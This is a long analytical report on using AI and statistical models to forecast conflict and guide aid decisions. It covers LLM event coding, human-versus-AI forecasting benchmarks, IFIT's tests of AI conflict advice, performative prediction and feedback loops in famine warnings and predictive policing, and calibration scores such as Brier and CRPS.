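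These two studies are weak evidence about today's models, which are much better at working with numbers and long documents. Still, the studies give the ministry a reason to run its own check. It could ask the system to forecast several past months in the border region, all after the training cutoff, and see whether the forecasts change when the recent data change. If the system gives the same forecast for a quiet month and a violent one, it isn't using the data.

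### Turning reports into data

AI systems can also introduce errors earlier, when they turn written reports into the event counts that forecasts and evaluations rely on. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had models sort 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into ACLED's six categories, which include battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models matched ACLED's label for 62% to 79% of events. Two models that the researchers had trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED matched it for at least 94%, but they had an advantage because their training had taught them ACLED's own conventions.

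The general-purpose models' errors were systematic. Google's Gemma 3 4B labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. If the ministry used such a model to track the effects of its convoys, clashes between militias and soldiers could look like a wave of attacks on villagers.

Wording also affected the labels. In Nigeria, adding the word "unprovoked" to a report changed the label 21% of the time, compared with 4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed it 67% of the time, but that figure comes from only six cases. The specially trained models were much more stable.

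Muki and Owolabi also found that every model labelled events as violence against civilians less often when state forces were involved, which they interpret as bias in the models. But much of the difference must come from ACLED's records. One specially trained model showed a gap of 31 percentage points in Nigeria while agreeing with ACLED on 97% of events, and the remaining 3% could account for only about six of those points. The evidence of bias is better for Mistral 7B, which was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise a recorded attack on civilians in Nigeria when state forces had carried it out.

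All four general-purpose models were small enough to run cheaply, and larger ones would probably do better. But a monitoring office that has to process thousands of reports may choose a small model to save money. It should have people label a sample of the reports and check whether the model's errors favour one side.

### How AI compares with skilled human forecasters

Broader forecasting tests give a much better picture of AI's ability. The best known is ForecastBench, which uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to the research group Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets and others are generated from databases, including ACLED. When ForecastBench was introduced in 2024, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat the best language model.

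By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

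This comparison uses human forecasts from 2024 and adjusts statistically for the AI systems having answered different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this approach in *Not So Fast*. Superforecasters quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where AI benefits from quick access to data. They also note that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

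A newer contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. On December 1, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

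Some sceptics have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that they were close, but was by then working with an AI forecasting company.

The ministry should therefore treat the best AI forecasting systems as roughly equal to skilled human forecasters on general questions. They may still be poor at predicting violence in a quiet region, where there may be little recent news and skilled people also struggle. Neither the Middle East study nor the 22-country study compared its models with VIEWS, or with the rule that each year will resemble the last.

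A good forecasting record also provides little evidence about the effects of aid. A forecaster could give one probability of violence if food aid is sent and another if it isn't, but we can test only one of them. The two probabilities might also differ only because food aid tends to go to places already in trouble.

### Testing AI as a conflict adviser

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on negotiations and political transitions, has tested the advice AI systems give. In the study, which IFIT summarised in *From Prompt to Peace* (2025), researchers wrote three requests for help based on their work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico and sent them to six AI systems. Two teams of five reviewers scored the answers on ten criteria, including whether the system had asked about the user's goals and situation and whether it had warned of risks.

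IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) tested free versions of AI systems, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reviewers didn't know which system had written which answer. They gave 10 points for a "strong yes" on a criterion, 5 for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and −5 for a "strong no". Totals could range from −50 to 100, and IFIT set the pass mark at 50, the total for a "yes" on every criterion.

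The average score in 2025 was 26.7. IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same scenarios and newer versions of the six systems. Its *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the average rose to 37.1 but no system passed.

| System | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
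| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

Each score is based on only three answers, so small differences between systems mean little. Gemini's fall from first place to fifth may show how much luck is involved.

In 2025 the systems did worst at asking questions. They averaged 0.1 out of 10 for checking the user's goals and 0.2 for checking the context, compared with 5.7 for favouring local approaches. Several asked only whether the user wanted a draft statement or manifesto. One recommended contacting Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo without asking whether that was safe. Another advised a civic leader in a war zone to stay visible and didn't mention that this could be fatal.

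Much of the weakness was easy to fix. In August 2025 IFIT began the Syrian and Mexican requests with a paragraph telling the systems to follow basic good practice. The average score rose by 17.3 points, according to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025). That was more than the models improved over the following year without such instructions. ChatGPT reached 59.7 and DeepSeek 50.3, both above the pass mark. Nearly two-thirds of the average gain came from three criteria: checking goals, checking context and warning about risks.

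However, IFIT had based the instructions on the scoring criteria, so the systems had in effect been told how they would be scored. The retest also left out the Sudanese scenario, which may have been harder or easier than the other two. The result shows that the systems could ask useful questions when told to, but not that their recommendations got better.

### What a score for good practice measures

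IFIT's reviewers judged how the systems went about giving advice. Nobody followed the advice and recorded what happened, so the scores don't measure how often it would have prevented or caused violence. An adviser could ask every recommended question, list the risks and still propose a plan that gets people killed, or could ask nothing and happen to propose the right plan.

There is still a good argument for scoring whether a system follows good practice. Whether food aid helps seems to depend on local conditions, and a system that lacks this information and doesn't ask for it can't tell whether the aid is likely to backfire. Warnings also matter because a user who knows the risks can reject the plan. A very low score is therefore a reason to distrust a system, while a high score rules out only some obvious errors.

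The test may also understate how useful the models' advice would be in practice. IFIT scored a single reply to a short request. A ministry would send a long briefing, follow it with several rounds of questions, and probably pay for a stronger model. An answer that stated its assumptions and offered a plan for each could also be as useful as one that began with questions.

Other experts judged the same four brands more favourably in the same year. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report that three faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that the college uses to test senior officers' strategic thinking, and all four passed. They may have passed this test and failed IFIT's because the War College examiners asked the questions, whereas IFIT wanted the systems to ask them. Neither the War College nor IFIT observed any outcomes.

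Testing advice by its results is difficult but possible. In a trial in Liberia, reported by Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair in 2014, residents of randomly chosen towns learned how to negotiate and mediate disputes. A year later those towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence over land than the comparison towns, but more extrajudicial punishment. Reviewers scoring the training materials for good practice could easily have missed that side effect. A similar trial could give some local mediators an AI adviser and compare how well their agreements last with how well other mediators' agreements do.

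### How people weigh AI advice

The damage poor advice can do depends on how readily people follow it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an early experiment on this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, and some could change their answer after seeing a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

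If officials respond as the participants did, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to trust it too much than no training would. But the participants were members of the public, and an aircraft's identity is much easier to check than the effect of a food convoy.

Muki and Owolabi warn that analysts defer to algorithms even when local reports contradict them, but the evidence on officials is less clear. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), one of the studies they cite, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to look for benefit fraud, so they may have been unusually wary.

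Following AI advice can also improve people's judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One group used a model instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and a second used one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both groups were about a quarter more accurate than a third group, which used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The first group did clearly better than the second only when the researchers excluded one unusual question.

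Even a deliberately flawed assistant helped, which is encouraging, but the participants may not have noticed the flaws. The experiment measured forecasts, so it can't show whether people would spot a confident recommendation that would make a conflict worse.

There is little public evidence about how governments and mediators use such advice. The director of IFIT and one of its advisers say that local peacemakers increasingly turn to AI models for advice, but their announcement doesn't describe a case. In a well-documented use of AI in mediation, the UN consulted people in Yemen and Libya in 2020 through Remesh, a program that uses AI to group participants' typed answers and estimate how many others agree with each one. This can help a mediator learn what people want, but the program doesn't recommend a course of action.

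Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. His office said he didn't share sensitive information with them. Private consultations like these leave no public record of what the AI recommended, so outsiders can't compare the advice with what happened next.

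## How acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Outsiders would struggle to judge the advice governments received, even with a full record of it, because following advice changes the events that would have tested it. If a ministry sends food to a district after a warning of violence and the district stays calm, the warning may have been wrong, or the food may have prevented the violence. Researchers call a forecast performative when people's reactions to it change the outcome.

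Some performative forecasts are self-defeating. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. Other performative forecasts are self-fulfilling. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

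A forecast can also distort data by changing which events people record. Google Flu Trends estimated flu from web searches, and its estimates were too high from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac (2016) report in *To predict and serve?* that many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun to steer healthy people towards flu searches.

A single forecast of violence may bring aid that calms a district, frighten traders into hoarding grain, and attract monitors who record clashes that nobody would otherwise have reported.

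### What retraining does to a model

Suppose that a hundred districts each have a 40% risk of an outbreak of violence next year if nobody acts, and a model correctly forecasts this risk. A ministry sends aid to any district with a forecast risk of at least 30%, and the aid halves the risk. All hundred districts get aid, and about 20 have outbreaks.

The forecast now looks twice as high as it should have been. If the model's builders retrain it on the latest year, it will forecast 20%, the ministry will stop the aid, and the risk will return to 40%.

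| Year | Forecast | Aid sent | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 |

The forecast is 20 points off every year. Retraining also leads to an average of 10 more outbreaks a year than the 20 the districts would have had if the ministry had stuck with the original forecast. Training on all past years wouldn't help much. The forecast would drift towards 30%, and the ministry would send aid about half the time. Forecasts and outcomes would then agree on average, although the true risk would always be either 20% or 40%.

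The ministry needs p, the risk if nobody acts, for its decision rule, but the retrained model estimates the risk under last year's policy. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts what would happen if it were not used stays the same when retrained. Here, such a model would keep forecasting 40%, but it would also keep looking wrong. Its builders would need to reliably estimate what would have happened in the aided districts without the aid.

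### Whether a public forecast can be correct

With the 30% cutoff, no published forecast can be correct. A forecast of 30% or more brings aid, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a lower forecast brings no aid and leaves the risk at 40%. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts, argued that a correct public forecast can exist if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast leads to only a slightly different outcome. The cutoff breaks this condition because a small change in the forecast near 30% can change the risk from 40% to 20%.

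Let F be the published forecast and r(F) the risk once everyone has reacted to it. The forecast is correct if F = r(F). When F is 0, r(F) can't be lower than F, and when F is 1, it can't be higher. If r has no jumps, at least one forecast must therefore be correct. For example, the ministry could phase in aid so that the risk falls steadily from 40% to 20% as the forecast rises from 20% to 40%. A forecast of 30% would then be correct.

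This proof is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react. It also allows more than one correct forecast. At Merton's bank, a forecast of survival keeps depositors calm and a forecast of failure starts a run, so either forecast would come true. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would have no reason to choose the one that saves the bank.

The economist Robert Lucas described a more serious problem for policy advice in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists were comparing policies using models fitted to past data, but the patterns in the data depended partly on what people expected the government to do. For example, high inflation had tended to go with low unemployment. If a government raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and employers would come to expect the inflation, and the extra jobs would disappear.

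Militias that meet only an occasional convoy may leave it alone. If aid becomes automatic above a known threshold, they have a reason to plan ambushes, and effects estimated from the old convoys will no longer apply. Lucas wanted models built on people's goals and constraints, which should still hold when policy changes. That is a good aim, but researchers know much less about the goals of militia commanders than about those of firms.

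### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of the problem for machine learning. It uses five symbols:

- θ is the set of numbers (parameters) that determines a model's forecasts.
- Z is a case, such as one district in one year, made up of its features X and its outcome Y.
- D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model with parameters θ.
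- ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a penalty for the model's error on case Z.
- E is the average over cases.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues measure the loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about, and call this the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible PR(θ). A performatively stable model, θ*, is the best model for the data that θ* itself produces, so retraining doesn't change it:

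θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

In the district example with the 30% cutoff, θ is the single published forecast, and Y is 1 if there is an outbreak and 0 if there isn't. The loss is the squared error, (Y − θ)².

| Published forecast | Risk that follows | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.28 |

No forecast is stable here. The optimal one is 30%, the lowest that still brings the aid. It overstates the risk by 10 points, but the aid makes outbreaks rarer and therefore easier to predict. The most accurate forecast also reduces violence in this case, but only by coincidence. A forecast of certain war would have zero loss if it provoked the army into starting one.

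Retraining settles down if people's reactions are weak enough. In round t + 1, the builders choose the parameters that minimise the loss on data from D(θₜ), the distribution produced by the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε units, counting both how much probability shifts and how far. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ, so a larger γ means a more sharply defined best model.

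For squared error in the district example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. This means the actual risk must change by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast.

Phasing in aid between 20% and 40% fails this test because the risk falls by a full point for each extra point of forecast. Starting from 40%, retraining alternates between 20% and 40% and never reaches the correct forecast of 30%. If the risk instead starts at 40% for a forecast of zero and falls by only 0.2 points for each point of forecast, retraining gives 40%, 32%, 33.6% and then 33.3%, where it settles. This is close to the optimal forecast of about 36%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are always close together when reactions are weak and the loss is well behaved.

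A policy can be poor even when the forecast is stable. In this last case, about 33 districts have outbreaks, whereas full aid would have kept the number to 20. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. If Lucas was right, that assumption will fail once militias have watched the ministry follow its model for a few years.

### A forecast for each option

The ministry could avoid much of this by asking for a separate forecast for each action it might take. In the example, the forecasts are 40% without aid and 20% with it, and both remain correct whatever the ministry decides. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

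Boeken and colleagues show that this method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. It could fail if militias also read the forecast, or if officials send aid wherever they expect trouble based on private intelligence.

The difference between the two forecasts is the treatment effect, which is still hard to estimate. Another option is to forecast only a short way ahead, as some Covid-19 forecasters did, so that new policies have little time to affect the result. But a warning that comes too late to change anything would have little value for the ministry.

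Researchers disagree about what to aim for. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the details of a situation often allow a more practical solution than the general methods do. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for a stable point and recommends that institutions keep adjusting how they use a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence events, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. The ministry is in the doctor's position, so it should care more about whether a forecast leads to the right action than whether it comes true.

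### Famine warnings

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which USAID set up in 1985, forecasts hunger that its readers try to prevent. It rates hunger in each area on a five-phase scale, from minimal to famine. Every four months, its analysts forecast the next eight months from assumptions about rain, prices, conflict and how various actors are likely to respond. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* describes each forecast as an "if-then" statement.

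When FEWS NET's analysts expect that an area would be at least one phase worse without aid, they add an exclamation mark to its IPC phase. In its June 2026 outlook, FEWS NET (2026) rated several insecure provinces of Burkina Faso "Stressed! (IPC Phase 2!)" until September. It expected food aid to meet 50% to 75% of needs for at least a quarter of the people there. From October, after the harvest, it expected Phase 2 without the exclamation mark.

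Without the mark, a donor might conclude from a Phase 2 rating that the provinces don't need food aid, which is the mistake the ministry made in the hundred districts. FEWS NET also counts people in crisis as needing aid whether or not they already receive it. But the mark doesn't show how much worse conditions would be without aid, and the next assessment can't confirm that they would be worse, because it describes conditions with the aid.

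The forecasts are usually right, but only slightly more often than assuming no change. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts published since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen with the network's own later assessments. The forecasts gave the correct phase of food insecurity about 78% of the time, against 76% for that assumption, and nearly all the errors were off by one phase. Accuracy was about 92% in Uganda, which is usually food secure, but only 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Bertetti and colleagues attribute most of the errors in South Sudan to conflict. They also cite an earlier evaluation that found 84% accuracy overall, but much lower accuracy in severe food crises.

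Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, found that 61.8% of FEWS NET's medium-term forecasts for Somalia between 2017 and 2025 matched the later assessment, 26.6% were too high and 11.6% were too low. A forecast of Phase 4 (emergency) was followed more often by a milder phase than by an emergency.

Seyffer and colleagues interpret these overestimates as deliberate caution, which they consider appropriate for humanitarian work. But warnings would also produce overestimates if they brought in more food than the analysts had assumed. The largest overestimates came towards the end of major droughts or just after them, when the effects of returning rain and growing aid are hard to separate.

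FEWS NET's assessments may also be too low, in which case some of its forecasts only appeared too high. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) examined 10,000 assessments from a separate multi-agency system, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), and found that they tended to understate hunger. The IPC uses a scale compatible with FEWS NET's, and in Somalia the two systems' average assessments were almost identical.

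Accuracy can be a misleading way to judge forecasts, as two crises in Somalia show. According to research cited by Seyffer and colleagues, FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings before the 2011 famine, but decision-makers didn't act on them. In September 2022, analysts forecast famine in two southern districts by the end of the year. Agencies sent much more aid, and neither district crossed the famine threshold. Judged by accuracy alone, the 2011 warnings would count as a success and the 2022 forecast as a false alarm.

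### Patrols that produce their own data

Predictive policing software uses crime records to recommend where police should patrol, and the patrols then produce more records. Lum and Isaac studied this using drug crime records from Oakland, California, and the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors. In that algorithm, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby.

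Oakland's police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of poor, largely non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest grew, even though the real amount of crime in the simulation hadn't changed. Their research group, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this feedback loop can start even with representative data, because the data would become unrepresentative once the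 algorithm chose where police patrolled.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how far such a loop can go. In their simplest model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, A or B, and the chance of visiting an area equals its share of all recorded crimes. Let n be the number of crimes recorded in an area so far, and λ the chance that a visit there uncovers a new one. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

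λ_A n_A / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B).

When a police officer uses past crime records to divide time between two areas, the area with more records gets more visits, and those visits produce more records. If both areas have the same crime rate, the final split of the officer's time depends on the starting records and luck, and collecting more data never corrects it. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all their time in the area with the 11% rate.

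Ensign and colleagues also simulated police patrols using estimated rates of drug use in Oakland. If patrols had matched those rates, the area with the most recorded incidents would have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the area with the second most, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen area. In both cases, the simulated police ended up sending 100% of patrols to that area. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

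A correction to the program moved the simulated patrols towards the right shares. If police go to A 90% of the time, the program should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B. The correction assumes that visits uncover crime at its true rate, but real patrols may not.

A field experiment found no sign of biased arrests, but it used different data. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of target areas drawn up by either an algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's target areas, but arrests per crime were no higher.

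The algorithm in Los Angeles used records of burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report, so the data depended less on where police went. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for drug crimes or arrest data. The trial also can't show whether the analysts' maps were fair. Because the two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, a feedback loop that built up over months could have affected both. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

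Conflict records can have the same problem as drug arrests. Suppose a district has ten violent incidents a month, and four are recorded. Food aid reduces the incidents to five, but monitors arrive with the convoys, and four of the five are now recorded. The records show four incidents a month both before and after the aid, so the aid appears useless. A model retrained on these records would also treat the district as more dangerous than an unmonitored one with the same amount of violence. The ministry should record how it learned of each incident and where it had monitors.

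### Whether conflict warnings lead to action

None of this matters much if nobody acts on the forecasts. Monnier, Benett and colleagues argue in *Warning Without Response* that conflict warnings rarely lead to timely political action. Officials busy with existing crises want more certainty than an early warning can offer, and few systems specify what level of risk should trigger a response. Warnings often come when a crisis is already imminent, and sometimes nobody nearby has the means to respond. A system may also detect violence without identifying its causes, which leaves officials unsure what to do. An AI-written causal model might appear to supply the missing explanation, whether or not it is right.

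fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviews forecasting research and reports that policymakers often ignore predictions. In one experiment it describes, people with national security experience were more likely than others to disregard an algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The people who build warning systems know about this problem. Before the Data for Peace conference in Stockholm in June 2026, the organisers wrote on Uppsala University's conference page that early warning and early action in peacebuilding "remain underused and underfunded". The first panel discussed whether conflict early warning needed a post-mortem or a reset. The conference report, the Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026), examines whether the field is finally closing the gap between warning and action, and what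 trust, accountability and political will this would take. About 150 people attended in person and more than 1,500 registered for the online day, which shows considerable interest in early warning but is not evidence that warnings have changed many decisions.

Even the VIEWS team seldom learns how governments use its forecasts. According to its annual report for 2025, PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments are among the users, partly for internal planning, but they rarely explain how because of political sensitivities. The team counted more than 5,500 downloads from one UN data platform in 2025 but can't tell which decisions followed.

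The main exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build VIEWS forecasts into a fund that would release money before food crises. The fund had not opened when PRIO submitted the report in February 2026, so it had no results to measure.

This secrecy limits what anyone can learn from the record of VIEWS. If a government used a forecast to prevent a war, the forecast would count as a false alarm. Such cases are probably rare, because warnings seldom seem to lead to action, but they would become more common if governments took the forecasts more seriously.

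### How governments and armed groups might react

People may also change their behaviour to influence a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of loan applicants who alter their finances to get a better credit score. Applicants do this as long as they expect to gain more than they lose, and the bank then retrains its model on the altered data.

Governments have more power than loan applicants over the evidence about them. Sudan's government suspended its cooperation with the IPC in December 2024, just before the IPC reported that famine was spreading there. The same month, FEWS NET withdrew a famine warning for northern Gaza after its funder, the US government, objected to the population figures behind it. The objection may have had merit, but it shows the pressure a forecaster can face. A ministry's AI system might classify the missing warning as a sign of improvement.

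A government could also treat a forecast of unrest as a reason to arrest the opposition or send in troops, and so provoke the violence. Investors might leave a country that a forecaster rates as high-risk, which could make unrest more likely. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar effect in lending, where a bank makes default more likely by charging risky borrowers higher interest.

Public evidence of armed groups reacting to statistical forecasts is hard to find, but they can react to what the ministry does with a forecast without reading it. Insurgents in the Philippines similarly reacted to the village programme before it began. If militias learn that convoys go to districts with a forecast risk above some cutoff, they can wait there or move their attacks to districts just below it.

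The ministry could keep its forecasts secret to make this harder. But then outsiders couldn't check them, and residents would lose a warning that might help them flee or prepare. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the forecasts after a delay and keep convoy routes and dates secret.

### When many agencies follow one model

One agency's reaction may be too small to disturb a forecast, but many agencies reacting to the same forecast could. In the earlier case, each percentage point of forecast risk lowers the actual risk by 0.2 points, and retraining settles at a forecast of one in three. If six agencies react this way and their effects add up, each point lowers the risk by 1.2 points, until the risk reaches zero. A forecast of about 18% would still be correct, but retraining no longer reaches it. A forecast of 40% would bring enough aid to prevent every outbreak, so the next forecast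 would be zero, and the risk would return to 40%.

If the shared model misses one district and overestimates the need in another, every agency may miss the first, and the second may get six convoys when it needed one. Separate models would make some of the same mistakes, since they often use the same data, but the agencies would have a chance to notice where the results differ.

Famine relief already depends heavily on a few sources of information. According to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, governments and agencies use IPC assessments to allocate more than $6 billion in food aid a year. Some agencies release money automatically when forecasts cross a set level. Seyffer and colleagues describe a 2024 Red Cross plan for Somalia that requires both a drought forecast and a sufficiently severe FEWS NET forecast before releasing money.

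Cuts to USAID took FEWS NET offline in early 2025. When FEWS NET resumed, its *Global Food Security Update* (2025) had no district-level ratings and no new estimates of how many people needed aid. Agencies could switch to the IPC, but its forecasts would have set off the same triggers much less often. In some Somali districts, FEWS NET had forecast emergency or famine in 20% to 30% of months, compared with 0% to 10% for the IPC. Seyffer and colleagues conclude that agencies need to set separate trigger levels for each system.

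AI could make these reactions faster and more uniform. In *Using AI to Fight World Hunger*, Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) expect AI to trigger preapproved aid instantly and the results to improve the models. Speed would save lives in many emergencies. But a trigger is an abrupt cutoff like the one in the hundred districts. Also, feeding the results back without recording who received aid would lead the model to underestimate the danger.

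Ministries that consult the same language model could make the same choices without any formal agreement, and each might think its advice was independent. Before acting on a warning, a ministry should ask what other agencies are planning and which forecasts they used, because a convoy that would help on its own may add little if five others are already on the way.

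## Calibration checks before and after advice is followed

If an AI system forecasts a 40% risk of violence without food aid and a 20% risk with it, the ministry can eventually check how well such forecasts match events, but it is much harder to check whether aid would cause the 20-point drop.

### Reliability tables and the Brier score

A reliability table groups past forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group with what happened. In this invented example, a system made forecasts for 200 districts.

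| Stated risk | Districts | Districts with violence | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 50% | 60 | 21 | 35% |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The system is overconfident, especially in its highest forecasts. Where it put the risk of violence at 90%, violence occurred in 60% of districts. That group has only 40 districts, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap. The forecasts are still useful because districts with higher stated risks had more violence.

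The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if violence occurs and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier = average of (p − y)².

Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The system in the table scores 0.206. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

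Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, N is the total, pₖ is the group's stated risk, oₖ is its observed rate, and ō is the base rate, which is 30% in the example.

- Reliability, the first part, measures miscalibration. It is 0.026 here.
- Resolution, the second part, measures how much the observed rates differ between groups. It is 0.030, and it lowers the score.
- Uncertainty, the third part, depends only on the base rate. It is 0.210.

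A forecaster who gave every district a 30% risk would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.210, almost as good as the system, but wouldn't help the ministry decide where to send the trucks. If the ministry read the system's 10%, 50% and 90% as 15%, 35% and 60%, the system's score would improve to 0.180. Miscalibration is often easy to repair in this way, as long as the system keeps making the same errors. Poor resolution is harder to repair, because relabelling can't separate dangerous districts from safe ones that the system gave the same number.

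### Scoring ranges and whole distributions

Forecasters of death tolls often give a range, such as a 90% interval, which should contain the outcome about 90% of the time. The share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals is called coverage. Forecasters can easily achieve good coverage with uselessly wide intervals, so Hegre and colleagues, who organised the VIEWS forecasting challenge, also use a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval. A range of 0 to 100 deaths scores 100 if the outcome is inside it, and 100 + 20 × 50 = 1,100 if 150 people die.

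Their main measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), uses the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and let y be the actual number. A perfect forecast would be a step that stays at 0 below y and jumps to 1 at y. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast and that step:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The organisers illustrate it with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120.

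| Actual deaths | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 × 0.1² = 1.01 | 120 × 0.5² = 30 |
| 101 | 101 × 0.9² = 81.81 | 101 × 0.5² + 19 × 0.5² = 30 |
| Average of the two | 41.41 | 30 |

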